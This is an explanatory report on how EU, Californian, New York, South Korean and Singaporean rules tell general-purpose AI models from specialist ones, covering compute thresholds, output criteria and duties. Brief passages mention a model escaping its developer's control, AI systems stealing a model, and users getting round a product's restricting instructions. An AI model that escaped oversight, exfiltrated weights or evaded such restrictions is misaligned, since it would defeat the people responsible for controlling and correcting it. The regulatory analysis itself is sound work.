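# Where to draw the line between general-purpose and specialist AI systems

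## What separates a general-purpose AI system from a specialist one

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, such as writing, translating, programming and answering questions. Specialist AI, which researchers also call narrow or task-specific AI, does one kind of task or a few closely related ones. Lawmakers and AI companies sort products into these two groups because many legal duties and safety rules apply to only one of them. Most products are easy to sort, but some are hard to classify.

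A chatbot such as ChatGPT is clearly general-purpose. It can draft a letter, explain a tax form or find the mistake in a computer program, and its developers did not have to plan for each of those requests.

A weather-forecasting model is also easy to classify as a specialist. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes one that represents the atmosphere as 82 variables: six quantities, such as temperature and wind, at 13 pressure levels, and four more at or near the surface. From these it predicts how each variable will change over the next 12 hours. Its developers trained it on weather records from 1979 to 2018. It does not work with words, so it cannot discuss a contract or even the weather. Making such a model bigger does not make it general. The larger of the two weather models in *LaDCast* (2025) still only forecasts weather, although it has 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training),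 more than some language models have.

Most of the difficulty in drawing the line comes from specialist products built on general-purpose models. One example is a contract-review tool. A software company pays for access to the chatbot's model, adds written instructions, a library of standard clauses and a page where lawyers can upload documents, and sells the result to law firms as a way to find risky terms. The law firms have bought a specialist product, but it runs on the same model that other people use to draft letters and fix programs.

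### Models and systems

Part of the problem is that the contract tool consists of a model and a system built around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a present-day AI model as "trained parameters and their architecture", where the architecture specifies how the parameters turn inputs into outputs. An AI system is one or more models together with an interface to the outside world and the configuration that joins the parts. By this definition, the tool's upload page, clause library and system prompt (the standing instructions the company places before each user's request) belong to the system. If the company attached a small set of extra trained parameters to adapt the model to legal work, those would belong to the model. A filter that screens the answers is part of the system, though it may contain a small trained model of its own.

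The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, rests on a similar distinction. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains in its guidance on the Act that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. But Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Act for the Working Programmer* that the legislators never defined "AI model". Sun and colleagues searched regulations, technical standards and academic papers and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models and related terms. Companies also use the words loosely. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, while Google's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters that belong to the product around the model.

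The boundary between general-purpose and specialist systems can determine who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the components they had added led the model to produce the material.

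### How developers make and adapt a model

Developers have usually trained specialist models by supervised learning, using examples of one task paired with the right answers. A bank might train a model on past loans, each marked as repaid or not. General-purpose models start with self-supervised training, in which the data supply the answers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes one version for text, in which the developer hides words at random and trains the model to fill the gaps. Given "The tenant shall pay the ___ on the first of each month", the model has to supply "rent". Many chatbots' models instead learn to predict the next word, which the text also supplies. A model that can do this for sentences on any subject must have formed some internal representation of how words relate, which developers can then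 use for tasks that nobody trained the model to do.

Developers and their customers can adapt the finished model in several ways:

- **Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, usually to improve it at particular tasks. The contract company might train the chatbot's model on ten thousand contracts that lawyers had already marked up.
- **Distillation** trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The company might have the large model review a million clauses and then train a small, cheap model on the reviews.
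- **Scaffolding** is software around a model that plans steps, stores notes, calls tools and feeds the results back. A scaffold for the contract tool might split a 200-page agreement into clauses, have the model check each one and assemble the findings into a report.
- **Tool access** lets a system act through other software. The contract tool might look up a company in a public register, or email a corrected draft to the other side.

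Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, and distillation produces a new model. Scaffolding and tools change the system, sometimes a great deal, without changing the model.

### Training compute

Several of the rules in later sections use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a common estimate for large language models:

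C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Running the model forward to make a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four.

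Training a model with one billion (10^9) parameters on 17 trillion (1.7 × 10^13) tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^23, floating-point operations (FLOP).

Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can use more compute than a large one. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

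The formula suits models that use all their parameters on every token. For other designs, developers can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on chips running at half their top speed of 300 trillion operations per second also used about 10^23 operations.

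Regulators like training compute as a measure because developers can calculate it fairly easily, often before training ends. But it is a weak guide to generality because it doesn't depend on what the model learned. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the figure in the worked example, could still do nothing but forecast the weather. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and combines it with a condition about the type of output.

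### Five tests

The laws, company policies and research proposals in the following sections each use one or more of five tests. One test is how developers made the model, and training compute is one way to apply it. The table applies each test to the chatbot, the weather model and the contract tool.

| Test | General chatbot | Weather model | Contract tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did developers make the model? | General: self-supervised training on text of all kinds | Specialist: training on weather records | General: same model as the chatbot |
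| What does it output? | General: free text | Specialist: weather variables | General: free text |
| What can it do? | General: a wide range of tasks | Specialist: forecasting | Model general, product perhaps specialist |
| What does it connect to? | General: web, files, code runner | Specialist: weather data | Depends on the tools the seller adds |
| What does the seller offer it for? | General: almost any use | Specialist: forecasting | Specialist: contract review |

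Wang and colleagues classify a model mainly by how developers made it. In their view, a general-purpose model stays general-purpose even after fine-tuning for a single prediction task, because it still relies on the broad internal representation from its original training. By this standard, the model inside the contract tool is general-purpose however much legal training the company adds. Self-supervision alone does not make a model general-purpose, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some self-supervised systems serve specific tasks. The weather model is also self-supervised, since its training answers come from the record of what the atmosphere did 12 hours later, which nobody has to label. The chatbot's model differs because its training material was wide-ranging and its developers had no particular task in mind.

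A system's output is much easier for anyone to check. The chatbot writes prose, while a weather model such as the one in *FourCastNet 3* (2025) produces atmospheric and surface variables. Some legislators have tried to bring newer systems within their definitions of AI by adding the word "content" to a list of outputs such as predictions and decisions. Judged by its output, the contract tool is general-purpose because it explains its findings in prose. If the company redesigned it to return only a risk score from one to five, it would look like a specialist system, even though the model inside was the same.

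What a system can do is the question closest to the ordinary meaning of "general-purpose", and the hardest of the five to answer. It is simple to check for a weather model. *Sonny-ENS*, for example, keeps 2020 and 2022 out of the training data and uses them as test years. A chatbot has no single task to score, so researchers test it on collections of sample tasks, which often look little like the work people give it. With the contract tool, the tester also has to choose between testing the model and testing the product. The model can still write a recipe, but the product may refuse to if the company's instructions restrict it to contracts. A persistent user might get round those instructions. According to the European Commission, a system built on a general-purpose model is itself general-purpose if the model gives it the capability to serve multiple purposes. On that reading, the tool's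 status could depend on how well the company's restrictions hold.

Connections to other software can widen what a system does even when its model stays the same. A contract tool that can only read a clause library can do little beyond contracts. With a browser, an email account and the ability to run code, the same tool could do a good part of an office worker's job. Sun and colleagues classify AI agents, which use such tools to pursue goals over many steps, as systems because their tools and memory lie outside the model. A regulator who examined only the model would miss much of what the tools add.

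The contract tool is plainly specialist only when judged by the seller's stated purpose. A buyer can find that purpose in the contract or the instructions. But the seller largely decides the answer under this test, and the stated purpose may be much narrower than what the software can do. Hermanns and colleagues find that the AI Act classifies systems partly by capability and partly by the objectives their provider sets. They conclude that it is difficult to strictly classify systems built on general-purpose models.

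### Why the answer matters

In the EU, some legal duties depend on the type of model and others on how it is used. The provider of a general-purpose model (broadly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must document it, inform the businesses that build on it and publish a summary of its training content. Hermanns and colleagues note that a specialist model such as the weather forecaster brings no direct duties of this kind. A system for screening job applicants, by contrast, falls under the EU's rules for high-risk uses whether it runs on a chatbot's model or on a small model that does nothing else. Legislators have postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

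The contract tool can therefore involve two companies with different obligations. The chatbot's developer has the duties that apply to the model, even if it never deals with the law firms. The company that sells the tool would take on the duties for high-risk systems if it started selling the same software to employers for sorting job applications, with no change to the model.

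## The European Union's test: computing power and type of output

The chatbot's developer has duties under the AI Act because its model fits the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. The definition, in Article 3(63), depends on how many different things a model can do and contains no numbers. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for these models, has published a numerical rule of thumb for recognising them. A company first checks how much computing power it used to train the model and what kind of output the model produces. It then compares the result with what the model can do, and if the two disagree, the classification is based on the model's abilities.

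### The definition in Article 3(63)

The definition applies to "an AI model", so the parts of a product around the model, such as the contract tool's clause library, do not count. It mentions training on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale" as an included case, so such training is typical of general-purpose models but not required. Recital 97, one of the numbered paragraphs at the start of the Act that explain its purpose, also names reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Act does not classify a model mainly by how its developers made it, as Wang and colleagues would.

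The central requirement is that the model shows "significant generality" and is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), draft guidance published for comment in April, treats this as the decisive question. The word "capable" makes the test depend on what the model can do, so a general model that only law firms use, and only for contracts, still qualifies. "Competently" sets some minimum quality. "Distinct" suggests that near-identical tasks should not count separately. A weather model that forecasts temperature, wind and humidity, for example, is arguably still doing one task. The Act does not state how many tasks make a wide range, or how well a model must do them.

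The model must also be suitable for building into a variety of other systems or applications. Many specialist models could meet this condition, since an energy-trading program, a farming app and a flight planner can all use the same weather forecasts. It makes no difference whether the company distributes the model through software libraries, downloads, physical copies or APIs (connections that let other companies' programs use a model), all of which Recital 97 lists.

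Finally, the definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A model can be placed on the market without a public release. According to the European Commission, using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if the model is used for a process that is essential to a product or service the company provides to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

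### The Commission's numerical criterion

The Commission approved the content of its guidelines in July 2025 and formally adopted them that November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025). The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that departs from them takes a risk.

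In the July text, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose, subject to exceptions, if it meets both of these conditions:

- its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP; and
- it can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text.

Text includes computer code, and audio includes speech.

The Commission had practical reasons for not testing abilities directly. It did not think a precise list of tasks was feasible, because general-purpose models have so many uses. In the April draft, it also judged benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) "still too immature" to support reliable criteria. It may take them into account in the future. Many companies, some of them small, have to work out whether the rules apply to them, so the Commission also wanted something they could check easily.

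The compute threshold is based on recital 98, under which a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned by self-supervision from a large amount of data. The recital does not define "a large amount". Training compute solves this problem by combining parameters and data in one number. The European Commission set the threshold by looking at widely used models with roughly a billion parameters. Seven of the eight models in its annex used about 10^23 FLOP or more.

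The eighth, the 3.8-billion-parameter language model, fails the test although it is the largest on the list, while the smallest, with 600 million parameters, passes. Recital 98 alone would cover the larger model, if 3.3 trillion tokens counts as a large amount of data, but not the smaller one.

Well-equipped companies can reach 10^23 FLOP quickly. The annex lists a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes that training achieves half of that. At that rate, a thousand chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in a little over two days.

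Under the guidelines, developers count only the operations that contributed directly to updating the model's parameters towards the 10^23 threshold. They can leave out safety tests, experiments run for the staff to learn from and, in distillation, the training of the teacher model. A distilled model may therefore have abilities that its compute figure does not reflect. Developers may use any method of estimation as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A model reported at 8 × 10^22 FLOP could therefore have used just over 10^23, which would put it above the threshold.

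### The rise from 10^22 FLOP

The April draft set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^22 FLOP. A model with a billion parameters passes that after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

The European Commission explains the change in a footnote. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of the draft's reference models with less than 10^23 FLOP, purely for research. The Commission decided that these models did not represent those the Act should cover, and removed them from the list.

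This reason concerns who trained the models and why, not what the models could do. A university's model and a company's model trained with the same compute may have much the same abilities. The threshold is best understood as describing how much compute commercial developers typically use to train a billion-parameter model, an amount that is still changing. The revision reversed the initial classification of some companies' models. The draft would have presumed the 3.8-billion-parameter model to be general-purpose, while the July criterion indicates that it is not.

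The threshold's legal form also changed, from a rebuttable presumption in the draft to an indicative criterion in the final text, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Under a presumption, a company above the threshold would have needed evidence to the contrary to escape the rules. An indicative criterion is looser, although the Commission still describes departures from it as exceptional.

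### Why language counts for so much

The condition about output is meant to exclude large models with narrow abilities, such as those that forecast the weather. The European Commission argues that models trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. The Commission treats speech the same way as writing.

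The presumption in the April draft covered only text and images, so the European Commission had to add an example explaining that a speech-only model could still qualify if benchmarks showed that it could do a similar range of tasks to text models, about as well. The July criterion includes speech-only models directly.

The case for including image and video models is weaker, and the Commission concedes that they typically have a narrower range of abilities and uses. It includes them because they can produce a wide range of visual outputs, which can serve many different tasks. This comes close to counting variety of output as variety of task. A music generator can also produce varied outputs, such as a lullaby, a film score or an advertising jingle, yet the Commission treats making music as a narrow set of tasks. Perhaps the difference is that pictures have more kinds of use, from technical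 diagrams to product designs, but the Commission does not explain this in its guidelines.

### Exceptions in both directions

Because the criterion can misclassify models, the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a model that fails the criterion is general-purpose if it has both qualities. RTR, an Austrian regulator, likewise advises that general-purpose models can include models other than language models, such as those for classification.

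Most of the examples in the July text concern specialist models. The table covers eight of them, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. The European Commission concludes that none of the eight is general-purpose if it can competently do only the listed task.

| What the developer trained the model to do | Does it meet the criterion? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | Yes | It generates text |
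| Generate speech from text | Yes | It generates speech |
| Increase the resolution of images (upscaling) | Yes | It generates images |
| Fill in damaged or missing parts of images (inpainting) | Yes | It generates images |
| Play chess or video games | No | It generates no language, and no images or video from text |
| Model weather or physical systems | No | It generates no language, and no images or video from text |
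| Generate music from text prompts with lyrics | Yes | Sung lyrics count as speech |
| Generate sound effects, with some poor-quality speech | Yes | It generates speech |

Six of the eight models meet the criterion but are still not general-purpose, because their range of tasks is too narrow. The chess and weather models do not meet the criterion, and their narrow range confirms that they are not general-purpose. Task breadth therefore decides every case in the table. A company can start with compute and output, but it must then assess the model's range of tasks, which the Commission had thought too difficult to turn into a simple test.

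That question is easy to answer for these examples without a benchmark, because a program that only transcribes speech clearly does one job. The guidelines are less helpful for models of middling breadth, because they include no method for counting tasks. A speech model that can transcribe, translate, summarise meetings and recognise who is talking might count as doing four tasks, two tasks, or one task with several options.

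The sound-effects example helps clarify what "competently" means. The model in it can produce speech, so it can meet the output condition, but what it says does not stay consistent over even a brief conversation. Its ability to talk therefore does not add a useful task to its range.

The July text gives only one example of a model that meets the definition, a language model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text from the internet and other sources. The Commission treats the breadth of this training data as further evidence that the model can do many tasks. A company can also use training data to argue that its model falls outside the definition, by showing that it trained the model on one kind of data for one job.

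The April draft also gave the example of a model trained only on computer code. The European Commission considered coding a narrow set of tasks, so the developer might have been able to rebut the presumption. The July text omits this example. Code counts as text, so a code-only model above 10^23 FLOP meets the criterion, but the guidelines no longer indicate whether coding is too narrow for such a model to be general-purpose. The answer may depend on what the model can do. A model that completes half-written lines of code is easier to call a specialist than one that can use code to build a game, analyse a company's accounts and run a website.

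The July text gives no example of the opposite exception, a model that fails the criterion but is still general-purpose. Possible candidates include a small model distilled from a much larger one and a model with broad abilities whose output is neither language nor pictures.

### The problem with the upscaling example

The upscaling example does not fit the wording of the criterion, which covers models that generate images from text. An upscaler takes an image and returns a sharper version of it, and need not accept any text. The guidelines still treat the criterion as met because the model "can generate images".

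The wording of the April draft probably explains this. Its presumption applied to any model that could generate "text and/or images", which plainly covered an upscaler. The draft's example specified that the model could not produce images from a text description. The Commission later narrowed the criterion to text-to-image models and removed that detail from the example, but kept the old reasoning, apparently by oversight. But the inpainting example is new in the July text and relies on the same reasoning, so the Commission may instead be reading "text-to-image" loosely.

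A pure upscaler falls outside the definition on either reading, because it does only one thing. The choice of reading would matter for a large photo-editing model that sharpens, repairs, colours and relights pictures without taking text instructions. The literal reading would exclude this model unless someone showed that it was exceptionally general. The Commission's looser reading would presume that it was covered, and its developer would have to explain why it was an exception.

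### The second threshold, at 10^25 FLOP

The Act sets a higher threshold for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These are models whose reach, or whose actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights, could have a significant impact on the EU market. A general-purpose model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the first threshold. The thousand chips that would pass 10^23 FLOP in just over two days would take almost eight months to pass 10^25.

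The two thresholds also count different operations. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the European Commission expects developers, as a general rule, to count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training examples produced by another model), unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

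A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing capacity long in advance, they may have to notify the Commission before training starts. With the notification, the developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, using actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence. It cannot base this argument on its safeguards because, in the Commission's view, a model that is safe only because of its safeguards still poses a systemic risk that the company must manage.

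The duties apply until the Commission tells the company that it accepts the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP that has equivalent capabilities or impact. A company must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider a designation.

The Commission treats "most advanced" as a level that rises as the leading models improve, so a model just over the threshold may come to have a better argument for exclusion. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The 10^23 figure is easier to change because it appears only in guidelines.

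Only a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk class. A specialist model, such as a weather model trained with 10^26 FLOP, would not qualify, however much harm it could do. For a very large model with limited abilities, breadth therefore determines whether the developer has the duties for general-purpose models and the further duties for systemic-risk models.

### What each class of model must do

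Article 53 applies to the provider of any general-purpose model. According to the European Commission, the provider must keep technical documentation covering the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy use. It must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also give separate documents to companies that build products on the model, so that they understand its abilities and limits. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect copyright holders who have reserved their rights, and must publish a summary of the content used for training. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

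Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative. To qualify, they must let others use, modify and share the model, must not monetise it, and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

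For those models, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office; and
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and other security threats.

Developers of specialist models have none of these duties because, as RTR explains, general-purpose models are the only AI models within the Act's scope. But products built on specialist models can still be regulated as AI systems. For example, the developer of the speech generator in the table has no duties under Article 53 if the model can only produce speech. A company that sells a voice-cloning service built on it must still make sure that people can detect the audio as AI-generated, under transparency rules described in the European Commission's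 *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Act's bans on certain practices and its rules for high-risk uses can also apply. When the Commission proposed the Act, however, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

Classification also affects who enforces the rules. The Commission alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models. Enforcement against high-risk systems depends largely on national authorities, and many governments have been slow to prepare. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

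### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101. The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

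The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By his account, the AI Office expected companies to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. Providers of models classified as having systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

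Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required training summary, received questions about copyright. A company that does not reply can expect a second request and then a fine.

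The Commission's tone hardened after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of safety incidents, including how many had occurred and where they had affected the EU.

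These questions concern safety, security and copyright, not whether a particular model is general-purpose. This is unsurprising, since nobody doubts that the models behind the large chatbots are general-purpose. Disputes are more likely over models whose range of tasks is unclear or whose compute is close to a threshold.

In such cases the Commission starts from what companies tell it. Three civil-society groups and supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell object, in an open letter summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. The difficulty is greater at the lower threshold, because a company that considers its model a specialist does not have to notify anyone or prepare the documentation that the AI Office could use to check the compute figure. The Office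 may first hear of a wrong classification from outside the company's official reports, perhaps through its complaint and whistleblower tools or from a business that built on the model and never received the documents it needed.

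## Definitions in California, New York, South Korea and Singapore

The definitions in California and New York, like the EU's, depend on whether a model can perform many kinds of task. But the two states' rules apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's higher threshold. South Korea uses the same figure for its safety duties, whether or not the system is general-purpose. Singapore's guidance on generative AI is based on the type of output. The same model can therefore be subject to several duties in one place and none in another.

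### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "foundation model" as one "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A foundation model is also a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The text is in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

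A foundation model must meet all three conditions. The EU definition depends on what a model is capable of, whereas SB 53's also depends on what the developer designed it to produce. A company might argue that it designed a model only to write computer code, even if users have found many other uses for it. But SB 53's "adaptable" seems wider than the EU's "capable", since it could include tasks that the model can do only after further training.

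California's Act does not state how many tasks make a wide range, but this matters less than in the EU because few models reach the Act's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A thousand H100 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in almost eight months but would need more than six years to pass 10^26. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), an article on South Korea's AI law, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

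Developers must count the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the threshold. A model that starts just below the threshold can therefore cross it later. But a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The company selling the contract-review tool would apparently not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a frontier model on ten thousand contracts.

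All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, listing details such as the model's languages, output types and intended uses. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

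The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

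From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell before training if the rules will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour a compute threshold over a test of abilities. The legislature acknowledged the weakness of this approach in the Act's findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

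### New York

New York's legislature passed a different definition in June 2025, in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and later replaced it. The original text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had no condition about breadth. It defined a frontier model as any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or one made by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

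This clause addressed a weakness of compute thresholds, which can miss capable distilled models. But the bill defined knowledge distillation as training a smaller model with capabilities "similar or equivalent" to the larger model's, so a small model that had learned only contract review from a larger one would arguably have fallen outside the clause.

The duties also applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model could have produced what the bill defined as a frontier model without having any duties.

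The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers. The amending legislation, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the original provisions and adopts California's definitions almost word for word. It drops the distillation clause entirely. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendment also replaces the spending threshold for large developers with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. It cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. It also removes a ban on deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

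New York's duties remain stricter than California's in some respects. Frontier developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it at least every two years and contribute to the office's costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement.

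### Federal action on the state laws

Federal action does not appear to have changed either state's law as of early December 2026. According to Park, the Trump administration tried to use the One Big Beautiful Bill Act to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate passed the bill without that provision. In March 2026 the White House released a framework calling on Congress to pass national AI legislation, but a recommendation to Congress does not override state law.

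President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" but does not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The new name covers both weather models and chatbots, so it does not distinguish specialist systems from general-purpose ones.

The order's change of name also gives California no new definition to adopt. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with definitions in federal laws or regulations, where they suit the Act's purposes. Future federal rules could affect developers' duties more directly, because both states can let companies comply with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules instead of state rules.

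### South Korea

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The safety duties in Article 32 apply to AI systems whose "cumulative amount of computation for learning" reaches a level set by presidential decree. The president signed that decree, No. 36053, the day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*.

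The decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the figure the European Commission uses to recognise general-purpose models. Park explains that a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

None of these conditions concerns breadth. Park notes that the decree applies to AI systems in general, unlike California's law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that none of Korea's four relevant definitions mentions the ability to perform a variety of tasks.

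A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Fines under the Act are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and for the first year the ministry is investigating only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses.

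Park says no Korean model had reached the threshold by early 2026 and thinks the figure needs reconsidering. Developers can now improve a model's results by giving it more computing power while it works on a problem, and training compute does not include this.

The Act has separate rules for generative AI, which produces content such as text, sound, images and video. Companies that offer it must tell users in advance that a product uses AI, and must label the output. A logo on the screen is enough while the content stays inside the service. Content that users can download or share needs a watermark, and people must be able to see or hear the watermark on realistic fakes of sounds, images or video. These duties have no compute threshold, so they also apply to small models.

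Other rules cover "high-impact" AI in areas such as hiring, energy and medical devices. These rules depend on how a company's customers use a system, so they can apply to both specialist and general-purpose products.

### Singapore

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) describes generative AI as models that can produce text, images or other media. This description sets no minimum for training compute or for the number of tasks a model can do. The framework is voluntary, so developers of these models face no penalty for ignoring its recommendations on matters such as testing, incident reporting and the labelling of AI-made content.

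Other Singaporean documents do consider breadth. Schwab and colleagues recorded five definitions in Singapore, all in non-binding documents, and at least one mentions the ability to perform a variety of tasks.

### Four systems under four definitions

The table applies these definitions to four invented systems:

- a general language model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP;
- a small image generator, trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, that makes pictures from text prompts;
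- a weather model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP; and
- a small model distilled from a frontier model, which can do most of what its teacher can. Its own training took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and cost $6 million.

The New York column shows the law that takes effect in January 2027.

| System | California | New York | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | Foundation model, but below the frontier threshold | Same as California | Labelling duties only | Within the framework |
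| Small image generator | Below the frontier threshold | Same as California | Labelling duties only | Within the framework |
| Weather model | Not a foundation model | Same as California | Possibly safety duties | Outside the framework |
| Small distilled model | Foundation model, but probably below the frontier threshold | Same as California | Labelling duties; probably no safety duties | Within the framework |

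None of the four is likely to be a frontier model in California or New York, though the EU would presume that the language model poses systemic risk. Neither state would require the language model's developer to publish a transparency report or report incidents involving the model. If the company trained the model further, using slightly more than another 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would become a frontier model and those duties would begin.

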